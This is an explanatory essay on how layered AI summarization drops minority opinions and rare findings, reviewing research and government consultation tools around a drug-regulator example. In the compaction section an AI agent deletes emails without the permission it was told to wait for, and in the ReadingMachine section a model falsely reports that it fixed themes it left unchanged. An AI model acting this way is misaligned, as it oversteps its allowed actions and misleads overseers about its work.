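The researchers defined a minority in two ways. For each of two questions, they asked 1,000 new participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated those who said yes as the minority. They also used a program to compare the meanings of opinions with the same stance or topic and pick out the most unusual tenth in each group.

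People who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The gap averaged 0.036 across all ten questions for the opinions that the program picked, and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. It was 0.001 when the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random.

The gap for minority opinions was 34 times the random one, which is good evidence that it is real, but it is still small. Given how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.036 equals about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. However, the average might look much the same if a summary left out one in ten unusual opinions entirely and treated the rest like any others.

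It's also unclear how much of the gap is unfair. The two definitions identified mostly different people. One self-described minority member wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which was close to what many others said. The program identified someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha, which a good summary could reasonably leave out. The scoring model is also a rough measure. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20.

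### Who disappears from a parliamentary debate?

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* measures omission more directly, by checking whether each speaker appears in the summary. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, which it could not do for speakers the summary had left out. A program compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

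Standard measures can fail to detect when a summary omits someone's view. The researchers made up a three-person debate and scored several summaries of it on a common similarity measure. A summary that omitted one speaker scored 0.71, higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase that included all three.

In the real debates, a speaker's chance of being represented depended heavily on when they spoke. The two Claude models favoured early speakers. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma3, favoured late ones and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference.

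Adding structured layers did help. A model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then summarized the material under each heading across all speeches, and combined these summaries into a final one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published regression implies that, compared with a plain summary, the extra layers raised the score for a speaker in the middle of the debate from about 0.17 to about 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's score from about 0.46 to about 0.38.

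The layers did not remove two other biases. The Claude models represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, even when working from official English translations. Some of that loss may have happened in the translations. The models also included more of what left-of-centre parties said. Phi-4 showed a similar political bias, but only after the layers had reduced the effect of speaking order, because before that it left out too many speakers for the researchers to compare the parties.

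DeliberationBank found no clear effect of comment order in lists of up to 1,000. This may be because many comments make the same point, so a popular view appears throughout the list. The pharmacist's report appears only once, so it is more exposed to any bias against its place in the list.

### Aggregating opinions outside the model

Another approach is to stop the language model from deciding which side wins. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* tests this on film reviews, using a method called belief merging:

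1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about each of seven aspects, such as the plot, script and performances.
2. A program considers every possible set of verdicts on the seven aspects. There are 128 of them if each verdict is either good or bad.
3. For each set, the program adds up how far it is from each critic's opinions, and it chooses the set with the smallest total. If several sets tie, it averages them.
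4. A model turns each verdict into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a short summary.

The researchers compared this with asking a model to fuse all the reviews into one summary. GPT-4.1 graded the results out of ten. The table gives its grades for covering the important opinions and for showing where critics disagreed.

| Model | Coverage, direct fusion | Coverage, belief merging | Disagreement, direct fusion | Disagreement, belief merging |
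|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Belief merging greatly improved the output of the two Llama models, which had sometimes written computer code instead of a summary. It made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 noticeably worse at showing disagreement. On this evidence, anyone using a strong current model would have little reason to adopt the method.

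The arithmetic in the third step is also a problem for minority views. Suppose 60 of 100 critics like the plot and 40 don't. The verdict "good plot" contradicts 40 critics and "bad plot" contradicts 60, so the program records a good plot, and the final step receives no record of the other 40. The researchers present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but when critics' opinions are only positive or negative, their distance measure gives each aspect the majority's verdict unless there is an exact tie. The remaining contrasts are mostly between aspects, such as fine performances and a weak script.

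If the regulator used this method on ten drug reports, nine with a verdict of "safe" and one of "harmful", the combined verdict would be "safe". The first step is still useful, because a program could count the verdicts and report "nine safe, one harmful" instead. That would preserve the disagreement, but the regulator would still need to know what the harm was.

### Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asked the public what should be in a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organizations sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The government also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

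ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarizes all of this. Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the answers into themes, and people checked the results at several stages. Outside researchers advised on the method, partly to improve what ISED called "the search for meaningful minority opinions". Some passages of the published summary came directly from the models' output.

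ISED stated that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category, which allows for up to about 6,460 misplaced responses. Those could include every response that raised a particular rare concern. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the technology news site BetaKit, points out that ISED did not explain how it defined success, and that the summary doesn't give the number of people who held each view. "Many" could mean 500 respondents or 5,000.

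The expert reports are a better check because the government published them in full. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared them with the official summary and concluded that the summary had created an "illusion of consensus". His main example is trust in AI. ISED reported a general consensus that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, backed by certification and independent audits. According to Geist, nearly all the experts agreed that trust was essential, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted it quickly, while others warned that overly broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage.

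He found something similar on funding. Some experts thought government grants had become counterproductive because they protected companies from market discipline without bringing them customers. These experts wanted the government to buy more from Canadian companies instead. ISED's summary mentions support for both grants and better procurement, but not the argument that one might be undermining the other.

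Geist also used chatbots, uploading all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the major themes and areas of disagreement. ISED had used its models to look for common themes, so some of the difference may come from what each side asked for. Geist's chatbots may also have exaggerated the disagreements.

The official summary is also a little franker than Geist suggests. It mentions bureaucratic obstacles, outdated computer systems and risk-averse purchasing, and it describes people as divided between optimism and skepticism about AI. But Geist's main point has some independent support. BetaKit reported that Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who read some of the expert reports, said on LinkedIn that the experts often agreed on the problems but not on the solutions.

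None of this shows that the models smoothed over the disagreements. Civil servants can write bland summaries without AI, and a government may prefer not to publicize disputes about its policy. To find out where the disagreements disappeared, someone would need to compare the expert reports, the models' unedited output and the final text.

Some views were probably missing before any model read the submissions. Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and this consultation lasted only 30 days. Even a perfect summary would represent only the people who replied, and they may differ a lot from the public.

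### The UK transport department's tool

Britain's Department for Transport has built a Consultation Analysis Tool with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It can find and sort the themes in public responses within hours, a job that often took months. The department has used it on consultations about its national transport strategy and the rules for booking driving tests.

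Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes the method, based on a report the Turing Institute published in December 2025. Language models first propose themes from the responses, and people review them. Several models then match each response to themes, and the tool assigns a theme only if most of the models agree. Officials examine the results and choose representative quotations when they write their report.

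The models vote, not members of the public, so voting doesn't automatically favour popular opinions. A theme that only one person raised could still win every vote on that person's response. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, voting raises accuracy to about 90%. But if each model is right only 40% of the time on some unusual kind of response, voting lowers accuracy to 35%, just as it lowers accuracy with small studies that usually miss an effect. Models trained on similar material may also make the same mistakes, in which case voting helps less.

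The tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. As a safeguard, the prompts leave out demographic information. That prevents a model from using a person's stated age or ethnicity, but it doesn't help if the model has trouble with the way the person writes. The Turing report warns that models may do worse on poor English or slang.

The tool's developers thought it especially important to spend scarce staff time checking the themes, which seems sensible because one missing theme can affect many responses. The Turing report claims that, with human review, the chance of finding all the true main themes approaches 100%. But one person's report of a danger would rarely count as a main theme, and someone who reviews only the list of themes can't see what the models left off it.

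The pharmacist's comment might fit none of the themes, or it might go under "safety concerns" with 200 complaints about headaches. In the first case, officials could find it by reading every response that fits no theme. In the second, they could have a model list every specific claim of serious harm separately from the summary of opinions, even if only one person made the claim. Officials could then check those claims before deciding.

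## Does the shape of the summarization tree affect what survives?

The regulator could merge more than the current ten texts at a time and use fewer layers. It could also sort the reports before grouping them, or run every report through the tree twice. None of these changes requires a better summarizer, so they would be attractive if they worked.

### Fewer layers or smaller merges?

Merging 32 reports at a time would reduce the 1,000 reports to 32 summaries and then to one, so the liver finding would go through two merges instead of three. With an 80% chance of surviving each merge in the original tree, it reaches the root 51% of the time. The wider tree does better only if the finding's chance of surviving each larger merge is above about 72%.

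| Texts per merge | Layers | Survival rate per merge needed to match 51% | Words per input in a 300-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 94% | 150 |
| 5 | 5 | 87% | 60 |
| 10 | 3 | 80% | 30 |
| 32 | 2 | 72% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 51% | 0.3 |

If every doubling of the merge size cut the survival rate by about 6.5%, these trees would do about equally well. Wide trees are better if the drop is smaller than that, and deep trees are better if it is larger. Planting the same finding in trees with different merge sizes would show which shape is better for a given model.

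Even at the break-even rate, the wider tree is better for two findings that matter only together, such as the blocked liver enzyme and the heart medicine. Each finding usually has to survive one merge instead of two before they meet, which raises the chance that both survive from 41% to about 52%.

Later layers can be wider than the first because summaries are shorter than reports. A hundred 300-word summaries total only 30,000 words, which a current model can easily read at once. The regulator could merge the reports ten at a time and then merge all 100 summaries in one step. This would preserve the finding more often than the original tree if the finding survived the final merge more than 64% of the time.

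### Sending every report through twice

Suppose the regulator builds two trees from the same reports and reads both final summaries. If the trees lose the liver finding independently, both lose it about 24% of the time, so the regulator has a 76% chance of reading about it, compared with 51% from one tree. It's important to read both summaries rather than merge them, because merging adds another step that could drop the finding. At the usual 80% survival rate, that step would lower the chance from 76% to 61%.

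However, two runs of one model are not independent. If the first run dropped a finding because only one report mentioned it, or because it was in a table near the end, the second run will probably drop it too. Suppose half of all findings are conspicuous and reach the root 90% of the time, while the other half do so only 12% of the time. The average is still 51%, but a second run raises the share found in at least one summary to 61%, not the 76% expected if the runs were independent. Most of the inconspicuous findings would still be missing from both summaries.

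Shuffling the reports between runs should help when a finding was lost because of its neighbours or its place in the group. Using a different model or prompt could help when the loss came from the summarizer's biases. That gain may be modest, because Lee and colleagues did no better with two models than with one prompted to keep the caveats.

Duplicate routes also create a risk of double counting. If both final summaries report liver injury, the regulator may think that two studies found it, so each summary needs to identify the original report.

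### Who can stop a finding?

Economists have studied a similar problem in organizations that accept or reject projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging people who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one unit can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy does, but it also accepts fewer bad ones.

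Any layer of a summarization tree can drop a finding for good, just as any level of a hierarchy can reject a project. The alternative is to have several reviewers read each report and pass on serious findings separately. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), by the same economists, also covers committees, which approve a project when enough members agree.

Suppose three reviewers work independently. Each recognizes a real and serious finding 80% of the time, and wrongly raises an alarm about 5% of harmless reports. The results for the 1,000 reports would be:

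| Rule for telling the regulator | Chance that the liver finding gets through | False alarms from the other 999 reports |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers must agree | 51% | 0.1 |
| Two of the three must agree | 90% | 7 |
| Any one is enough | 99% | 142 |

The two-out-of-three rule looks good here, but it requires reading every report three times. It also depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes, and three runs of one model would not do so. The best rule also depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm. Sah and Stiglitz include the cost of evaluation because the errors that extra checking prevents may not be worth that cost.

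### Grouping under majority rule

If each node passes up only the majority's verdict, the way the reports are grouped can decide the result. The physicist Serge Galam has studied this as a series of elections. People form random groups of three, each group elects a representative by majority vote, and the representatives form new groups of three until one person is president. In *Sociophysics* (2008), Galam shows that if a share *p* of the people at one level hold a view, the expected share at the next level is

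*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term covers groups in which all three people hold the view, and the second covers groups in which exactly two do. A 30% minority shrinks to 22% after one level, 12% after two and 4% after three. Any share below half falls towards zero as levels are added, and in one of Galam's examples 43% support disappears in seven levels.

The 30% view disappears mainly because each vote passes on only the winner, not because there are several layers. If 27 people drawn from the same population held a single vote, that view would win only about 1.4% of the time, less often than in the three-level tree.

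A minority can also win if its supporters are in the right places. With 27 people and three levels, eight supporters are enough. Two sit in each of four bottom groups, so they win those four votes. The four representatives then fill two places in each of two groups at the next level, and the two winners outvote the remaining representative at the top. If the eight supporters sat at random, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

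The share needed to win falls as the tree gets deeper. With six levels, 64 supporters out of 729 could win, which is less than 9%. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017) warns that a very small lobby could take over a hierarchy in this way. Likewise, if the drug's manufacturer controlled the order of the files, it could arrange 19 unfavourable reports and eight favourable ones so that the final verdict was favourable, without altering any report.

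Ties can make the result more lopsided. If groups of four settle every tie in favour of the side already in power, the challengers need about 77% support to win in a hierarchy with many levels. In one simulation with 16,384 people, nearly 69% opposed the president, but everyone in the two levels just below the president was a supporter. Similarly, a summarizer that writes "no clear safety concern" whenever the evidence is balanced could turn deeply divided reports into unanimous summaries by the time they reach the final node.

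*Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* points out that the model applies to any process that repeatedly takes a majority. But its assumptions are strict. *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited* (2013) notes that the model assumes the people at the bottom hold their opinions independently. Reports from one hospital or company often resemble each other and may arrive together, so the groups would not be random.

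If each node keeps only the majority finding, no grouping can preserve the liver report, because the other nine reports outnumber it. Requiring each node to include the minority finding as well would do more to preserve it than any change in the grouping.

### When does a tree do as well as a flat design?

Engineers face a related question when they combine signals from many sensors. Each sensor can send a short message straight to a central computer, or intermediate nodes can combine the messages first to save energy. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, asked whether the intermediate nodes make the final decision less accurate.

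They fixed a limit on false alarms and studied how quickly the chance of missing a real signal falls as the number of sensors grows. A tree with sensors only at its leaves can't do better than the flat design, because the flat design's central computer could do all the tree's merging itself. But the chance of a miss often falls at the same exponential rate in both. This holds if the number of layers stays limited and nearly all the nodes are leaves, which happens when the bottom groups keep growing as sensors are added. The tree can match the flat design's rate even if each intermediate node sends only one bit, provided the rule for sending a 0 or a 1 is well chosen.

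Small groups don't meet this condition. Tay and colleagues give an example in which merging sensors in pairs is strictly worse than the flat design. If each sensor is right 80% of the time, their formulas imply that a tree of pairs needs about 1,170 sensors to match the rate of improvement from 1,000 in a flat design. Long chains seem to be worse still, with errors falling more slowly than exponentially. The result for pairs partly agrees with the table above, where merging two texts at a time requires a very reliable summarizer.

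The reassuring part of the theorem doesn't carry over to the drug reports, for several reasons:

- The sensors' observations are independent and follow the same probabilities, so each sensor contributes a similar amount of evidence on average. In the drug example, one report contains nearly all the evidence about liver injury.
- Every node knows how likely each message is if the signal is present and if it is absent. A language model has to estimate this from the text.
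- Messages arrive exactly as sent, while a summarizer can drop or change what it passes on.
- The system has to choose between two possibilities that its designers knew in advance. The regulator may not have thought of liver injury.

The one-bit messages show why the first difference matters. In the original group of ten, a node that multiplied the likelihood ratios correctly would send "harmful", because the liver report outweighs the other nine. But the next node would receive the same bit from a group with only slightly worrying results, so nine "safe" messages could outweigh this one even though it stood for a ratio of 10,000:1.

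### Giving each merge some of the original text

Another change is to let the upper nodes read passages from the original text. Ou and Lapata tested this on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, using two Llama 3.1 models. At each merge, the passages either accompanied the summaries from the layer below or replaced them.

They scored the results by comparing the facts in each final summary with those in a summary written by an expert. The score falls both for missing facts and for facts that the expert's summary doesn't support. These are the results for the larger model, with passages chosen by a program trained to pick out important sentences:

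| Method | Court documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with the text cut off at the model's limit | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary merging | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Merging original passages instead of summaries | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Merging summaries with original passages beside them | 49.7 | 45.6 |

Adding passages to the summaries helped a little, but replacing the summaries with passages made the results much worse. Details in the passages, such as casual dialogue, left less room for other events. Ou and Lapata also checked individual claims about one novel and found that 72.7% were correct with the added passages and 59.1% with ordinary merging, though one book is very little evidence.

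This method might not help the liver finding. One version searches for passages that match the summary, so if the summary omits liver injury, the search is unlikely to return the passage that reports it. In every version, the upper layers choose only from passages that the layer below selected, so a passage left out of the first selection can't be recovered. The tests also compared the output with ordinary expert summaries, which wouldn't show whether rare findings survived. To protect the liver finding, the program would need to select passages for their possible effect on the decision, without relying on what the summary contains.

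### Experts may prefer a summary that covers less

Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, tested trees on material much closer to the regulator's. They took 30 topics from Cochrane reviews, averaging about 25 studies each, and reduced each study to a one-sentence claim. Three models then summarized the claims, either as a plain list or sorted into categories. With one model, Mistral-7B, they also built a real summarization tree, summarizing each small category first and then merging the results.

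Experts compared the summaries with ten of the original abstracts per topic and rated how well they covered the main claims, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the figures for Mistral-7B:

| Input to Mistral-7B | Coverage | Average length in words | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 3.86 | 515 | 36% |
| Categories made by a model | 3.25 | 354 | 39% |
| Categories made by experts | 3.81 | 301 | 37% |
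| Tree, using the experts' categories | 3.51 | 252 | 58% |

The share of comparisons won comes from a separate task, in which other experts chose between pairs of summaries from all the models and methods. They liked the tree's summaries best of these four, even though those summaries had lower coverage than the plain list's. Across the study, neither coverage nor factual accuracy correlated with overall preference. The experts seemed to care more whether a summary was clear and easy to understand.

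The drop in coverage may have little to do with layers, because the tree's summaries were only about half as long as those from the plain list. With so few topics, chance could also explain some of the difference. All three models are old, and the study gives no coverage score for the plain list with the two larger ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3. The preference result is still a useful warning, because a regulator's office that chose its summarizer by asking staff which summaries they liked could end up with the one that omits more.

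### By similarity, at random or all at once?

If ten of the 1,000 reports mention liver injury, random grouping will put each of the ten in a different group about two-thirds of the time. Each would then be summarized with nine reports that don't mention it. Sorting by similarity could put all ten in one group. That group's summary would probably open with liver injury, so the next node would receive a clear warning rather than a passing mention.

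This advantage depends on what the sorting program compares. A program that compares whole reports might group a two-year trial with other two-year trials, regardless of the side effects it lists. Extracting the findings first and grouping them by outcome would be more likely to bring the liver results together. It could also bring the enzyme finding and the heart medicine together early, if the program detects the connection.

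A cluster's summary can still leave out its unusual members. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a cluster with two questions about booking train tickets and one about cancelling a ticket for a refund. The model summarized it as "Questions about booking train tickets." This illustration doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but Diaz-Rodriguez considers it a limitation of any method that represents a cluster by a single summary, and suggests listing the subtopics, which would add only a few words here.

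A cheaper version of his method also gives the model only ten documents from each cluster. If a cluster has 100 documents, choosing ten at random would leave out any particular one 90% of the time. He instead recommends a program that tends to pick documents that differ from those already chosen, which gives an unusual report a better chance of being included. Leaving most of the reports unread would still be unwise for a decision about safety.

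At the other extreme, a system can assign a separate agent to each document. In *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), one model listed what to look for without seeing the documents. Separate agents then searched one document each, and another model combined their findings. The test had 102 questions, with an average of about 11 documents each and a total length of 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. Another model graded the answers out of 100.

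| Method | All questions | Questions about a single fact |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the collection for the best-matching passages | 33.0 | 69.7 |
| One agent per document | 58.1 | 74.2 |
| All documents in one prompt | 68.0 | 86.6 |

In *SPD-RAG*, reading all the documents at once worked best, including on the questions most like a search for a lone finding. This agrees with Wan and colleagues, who found that a plain prompt with all the documents gave more faithful summaries than merging did. The comparison in *SPD-RAG* isn't quite fair to the separate agents, because they used a cheaper model, and their answers cost 38% as much. Ou and Lapata found that a single prompt did worse than merging on court documents and books when the texts were too long and had to be cut.

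*SPD-RAG* can also merge findings in several layers, grouping similar ones together. But on every question, the agents' findings all fit into one merge, so the layered merging never ran, and the results don't show whether grouping by similarity works better than grouping at random.

The regulator could combine the two approaches. The 1,000 full reports are too long for one prompt, but summarizing each in 300 words would produce roughly 400,000 tokens, which the largest context windows can hold. The liver report would then have a summary to itself at the first step, although it would share the final one with 999 others. The readers would also need instructions to report any serious harm they find. The agents in *SPD-RAG* worked from a fixed list of tasks, so an agent could do every task correctly and never mention liver injury if it wasn't on the list.

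## Can a warning be made to stay attached to a finding up to the top?

The liver finding can be cut for space at every merge, whatever the shape of the tree. One way to prevent this is to mark the finding with a *sticky flag* when someone first reads the report. Later layers must pass the flag on and can remove it only with a recorded reason.

### What a flag contains

A flag for the liver report could look like this:

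| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 437-1 (the first flag from report 437) |
| Claim, word for word | "Over two years, 25 of 3,000 patients on the drug and 5 of 3,000 on placebo developed serious liver injury." |
| Provenance pointer | Report 437, page 12, second paragraph |
| Contradicts | The drug is safe for general use |
| Severity | Life-threatening |
| Confidence | One randomized trial with monthly blood tests, not yet repeated |
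| Status | Open |

The exact wording keeps the details that give the claim its weight. The provenance pointer lets anyone check the claim against the original passage. Severity and confidence need separate fields because a single score could rank a doubtful report of a deadly harm the same as solid evidence of headaches.

### The merge rule

At each node, the model writes the prose and a program handles the flags:

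1. The program separates the flags from the ordinary text.
2. The model merges the ordinary text into a summary of up to 300 words. Flags don't count towards the limit.
3. The model can propose new flags, for example when two of its inputs conflict. The program accepts a flag only if it finds the quoted words where the pointer leads.
4. The program copies every incoming flag into the output. The model can add to the "contradicts" field but can't change the claim.
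5. If two flags seem to describe the same finding, the model can propose joining them. The program then lists them together, with both claims, both pointers and the higher severity rating.
6. A model or a person can close a flag by choosing from a fixed list of reasons and pointing to the evidence. The program logs the closure.
7. The program checks that every identifier that went in came out as open, joined or closed. If one is missing, it repeats the merge.

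Suppose report 437 goes into the first merge with nine favourable reports. The model's summary omits the report's finding of liver injury, but the program attaches the flag. At the second merge, the model tries to close the flag because the other 99 reports in this branch mention no liver injury. The program blocks this because the permitted reasons for closing a flag include a laboratory error or a retraction, but not being outnumbered. At the final merge, another summary includes the advice that patients need no routine blood tests, and the model adds this to the "contradicts" field. The regulator receives a favourable 300-word summary, the flag, and a note that following the summary's advice would let the injury go unnoticed.

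If the program works, the finding's chance of reaching the root is the chance that the first reader flags it. If that is 80%, it is well above the 51% for three ordinary merges. But the rule doesn't help with a finding that nobody flags. The blocked liver enzyme and the heart medicine would probably both go unflagged, since each looks harmless alone.

### Is a separate list better than a stronger prompt?

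The best evidence concerns instructions to chatbots. In an experiment reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each long session contained a lasting instruction, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form." Software then summarized the session to free up space. On average, the summaries kept 17% of these instructions.

Labelling the instruction as important helped a little, raising one summarizer's retention from 9% to 22% in one set of sessions, but no summarizer in that comparison got above 40%. Retention on ordinary chats, the hardest material, also stayed below 40% when the summarizers were prompted to look for such instructions.

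Wang and colleagues then had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instructions into a separate list. The software attached this list after summarizing. The list held over 90% of the instructions in all three types of session, including the ordinary chats. This is good evidence for storing warnings separately from the summarized text, although an instruction is easier to recognize than a decisive finding. The retention score also doesn't penalize a list for collecting irrelevant remarks.

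A warning can survive summarization and still not be followed. In another experiment, an AI agent was told to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. It obeyed until the software summarized the session, then deleted emails in 30 of 100 continued sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100.

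*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can often recover lost details by rereading its files, but can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. The regulator's office can recover lost details because it still has all 1,000 reports, but it needs to know which one to open.

### ReadingMachine

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a system that keeps individual claims on file and checks summaries against them. A model read 152 industrial policy documents in short pieces and extracted claims relevant to five research questions. It then reread each document for arguments that spanned several pieces. The system sorted the resulting 17,752 claims into 34 themes and summarized each theme.

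Morrissey added a category for conflicts because models tend to smooth over disagreement. The category covers only incompatible claims that take clearly opposed positions. The liver report might not qualify, since the other 999 reports don't mention this injury.

After each theme summary, a model listed the assigned claims that the summary had left out, and another step rewrote the summary to include them. The system then revised the themes and repeated the process. It stopped after five passes, when the themes were stable. The model listed 14,008, 15,092, 15,318, 14,927 and 15,657 missing claims on those passes.

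These numbers are high for a collection of 17,752 claims, and they didn't fall. Morrissey gives several reasons. The checker was deliberately strict, each pass wrote new summaries that lost the earlier repairs, and some claims may have been present in more general terms. A more general claim wouldn't help the regulator if "serious liver injury" had become "safety concerns". The counts also come from before the missing claims were put back, so they don't show how many were absent from the final text.

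About a third of the citations also disappeared from the final text during development. When Morrissey asked the model to rewrite the text with them included, it restored only about a third of the missing ones. Asking for a patch worked better. The model supplied the exact sentence to change and its replacement, and a program inserted the replacement. The final text cited 137 sources. Morrissey thinks the remaining losses occurred because the model sometimes misquoted the sentence, so the program couldn't find it. The third step of the merge rule has the same weakness. The program could tolerate differences in spacing or punctuation, but it should still reject a changed number.

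When Morrissey told the model to fix overloaded themes, it sometimes returned them unchanged with a false report that they were fixed. This is a good reason to have a program compare the identifiers instead of relying on the model's report that it kept every flag.

The citation and repair failures came up while Morrissey was developing the system. The counts of missing claims come from a single run, which took about 14 hours and cost about $300. Staff at Oxfam America, the charity whose research questions guided it, found the output coherent. But nobody has independently validated the system or compared it with an ordinary summarization tree, and Morrissey presents the run as a demonstration. The system does not try to judge the quality of evidence, so it might preserve the liver trial and a worthless anecdote equally well.

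### Notes that nobody can rewrite

*ConCise* takes the rule against rewriting further. Its system answers a question through several rounds of searching and reading. After each round, it adds a short conclusion to a list and discards the documents. In later rounds, the system can read the earlier conclusions but can't edit them.

The researchers tested this with three models, two sets of questions and two search methods, making 12 combinations. By the fourth round, the input was 64.63% shorter on average than when the system kept all the earlier text. Accuracy rose in five combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one. On average, it rose by 8.37 percentage points with the simpler search method and fell by 1.07 points with the one trained for searching. Each combination was run only once, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

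The experiment compared the list with the full text, so it doesn't show that adding conclusions works better than rewriting a summary. The argument for that is theoretical. If *cₖ* is the conclusion from round *k* and *Cₜ* is the list after a later round *t*, then

*H*(*cₖ* | *Cₜ*) = 0,

which means that someone who has the list has no uncertainty about what the earlier conclusion was. This is true because the list contains an exact copy. The proof doesn't cover facts that the model failed to extract in the first place, and it applies equally to mistakes.

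One test question asked which of two film directors died first. The system first concluded that it couldn't tell, repeated this in later rounds despite new evidence, and ended with the wrong answer. The version with the full text answered correctly. *ConCise* suggests holding back uncertain conclusions until more evidence arrives, but that could also hold back a lone warning about liver injury.

A safer approach is to let later evidence change a flag's status but keep the original claim. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which add-only memories did worse than no memory once facts had reversed, while revoking contradicted entries preserved accuracy. If a much larger trial found no liver injury, for example, the program could attach that result to the flag. The regulator would then have both trials and could decide whether the second settles the matter.

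### Labels for uncertainty

Words such as "may" and "suggests" are easily lost in rewriting. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models paraphrase, simplify or rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports. Up to 75% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% of them had become more certain after one round and 40% after five.

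Claims changed most often when models rewrote single sentences as news. In tests on whole academic abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the matched claims changed, mostly towards greater certainty. Telling the models to preserve certainty and giving them other instructions about accuracy reduced changes in paraphrased scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models then strengthened claims about as often as they weakened them.

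Spoken hedges may be especially likely to get lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening video transcripts mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt. In the drug example, "the drug appears safe" could become "the drug is safe" within one or two layers of summary. A program can copy a fixed label without this risk.

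Medicine already has such labels. The widely used GRADE system rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, recommends giving the rating wherever the result appears, along with the reasons for lowering it. "Moderate certainty, because only 30 patients had liver injury" would fit easily in a flag. But a node can't rely on its inputs to contain ratings, because *Certainty of evidence assessment in high‐impact medical journals* found that only about a third of the systematic reviews it examined had assessed certainty.

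The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two sets of labels. One describes probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The other describes confidence, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees. A summarizer using the confidence scale could rate a lone finding too low by counting the 999 reports that never measured liver injury as disagreement.

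In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries took the IPCC's probability words to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Readers also disagree with one another about hedges in ordinary prose. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

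Models are no more reliable with hedging words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models used them inconsistently. A flag should therefore carry the original label with the numbers and reasons behind it, and later nodes shouldn't reword the label.

Even when readers understand a label, it doesn't determine the decision. Suppose the regulator weighs all the evidence and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the drug is harmful. If a wrong approval causes a loss of 100 units and a wrong refusal a loss of 1, approving has an expected loss of 10 units and refusing 0.9, so the regulator should still refuse. "Low certainty" may be a reason to investigate a serious harm quickly, so it should never be enough to close a flag.

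### Fifty false flags

The merge rule preserves false flags as reliably as true ones. Suppose a model reads each report separately and has a 90% chance of flagging the liver finding, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999 reports. The regulator should expect about 50 false flags and 0.9 true ones, so under 2% of the flags would be true.

| Reports wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
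|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |

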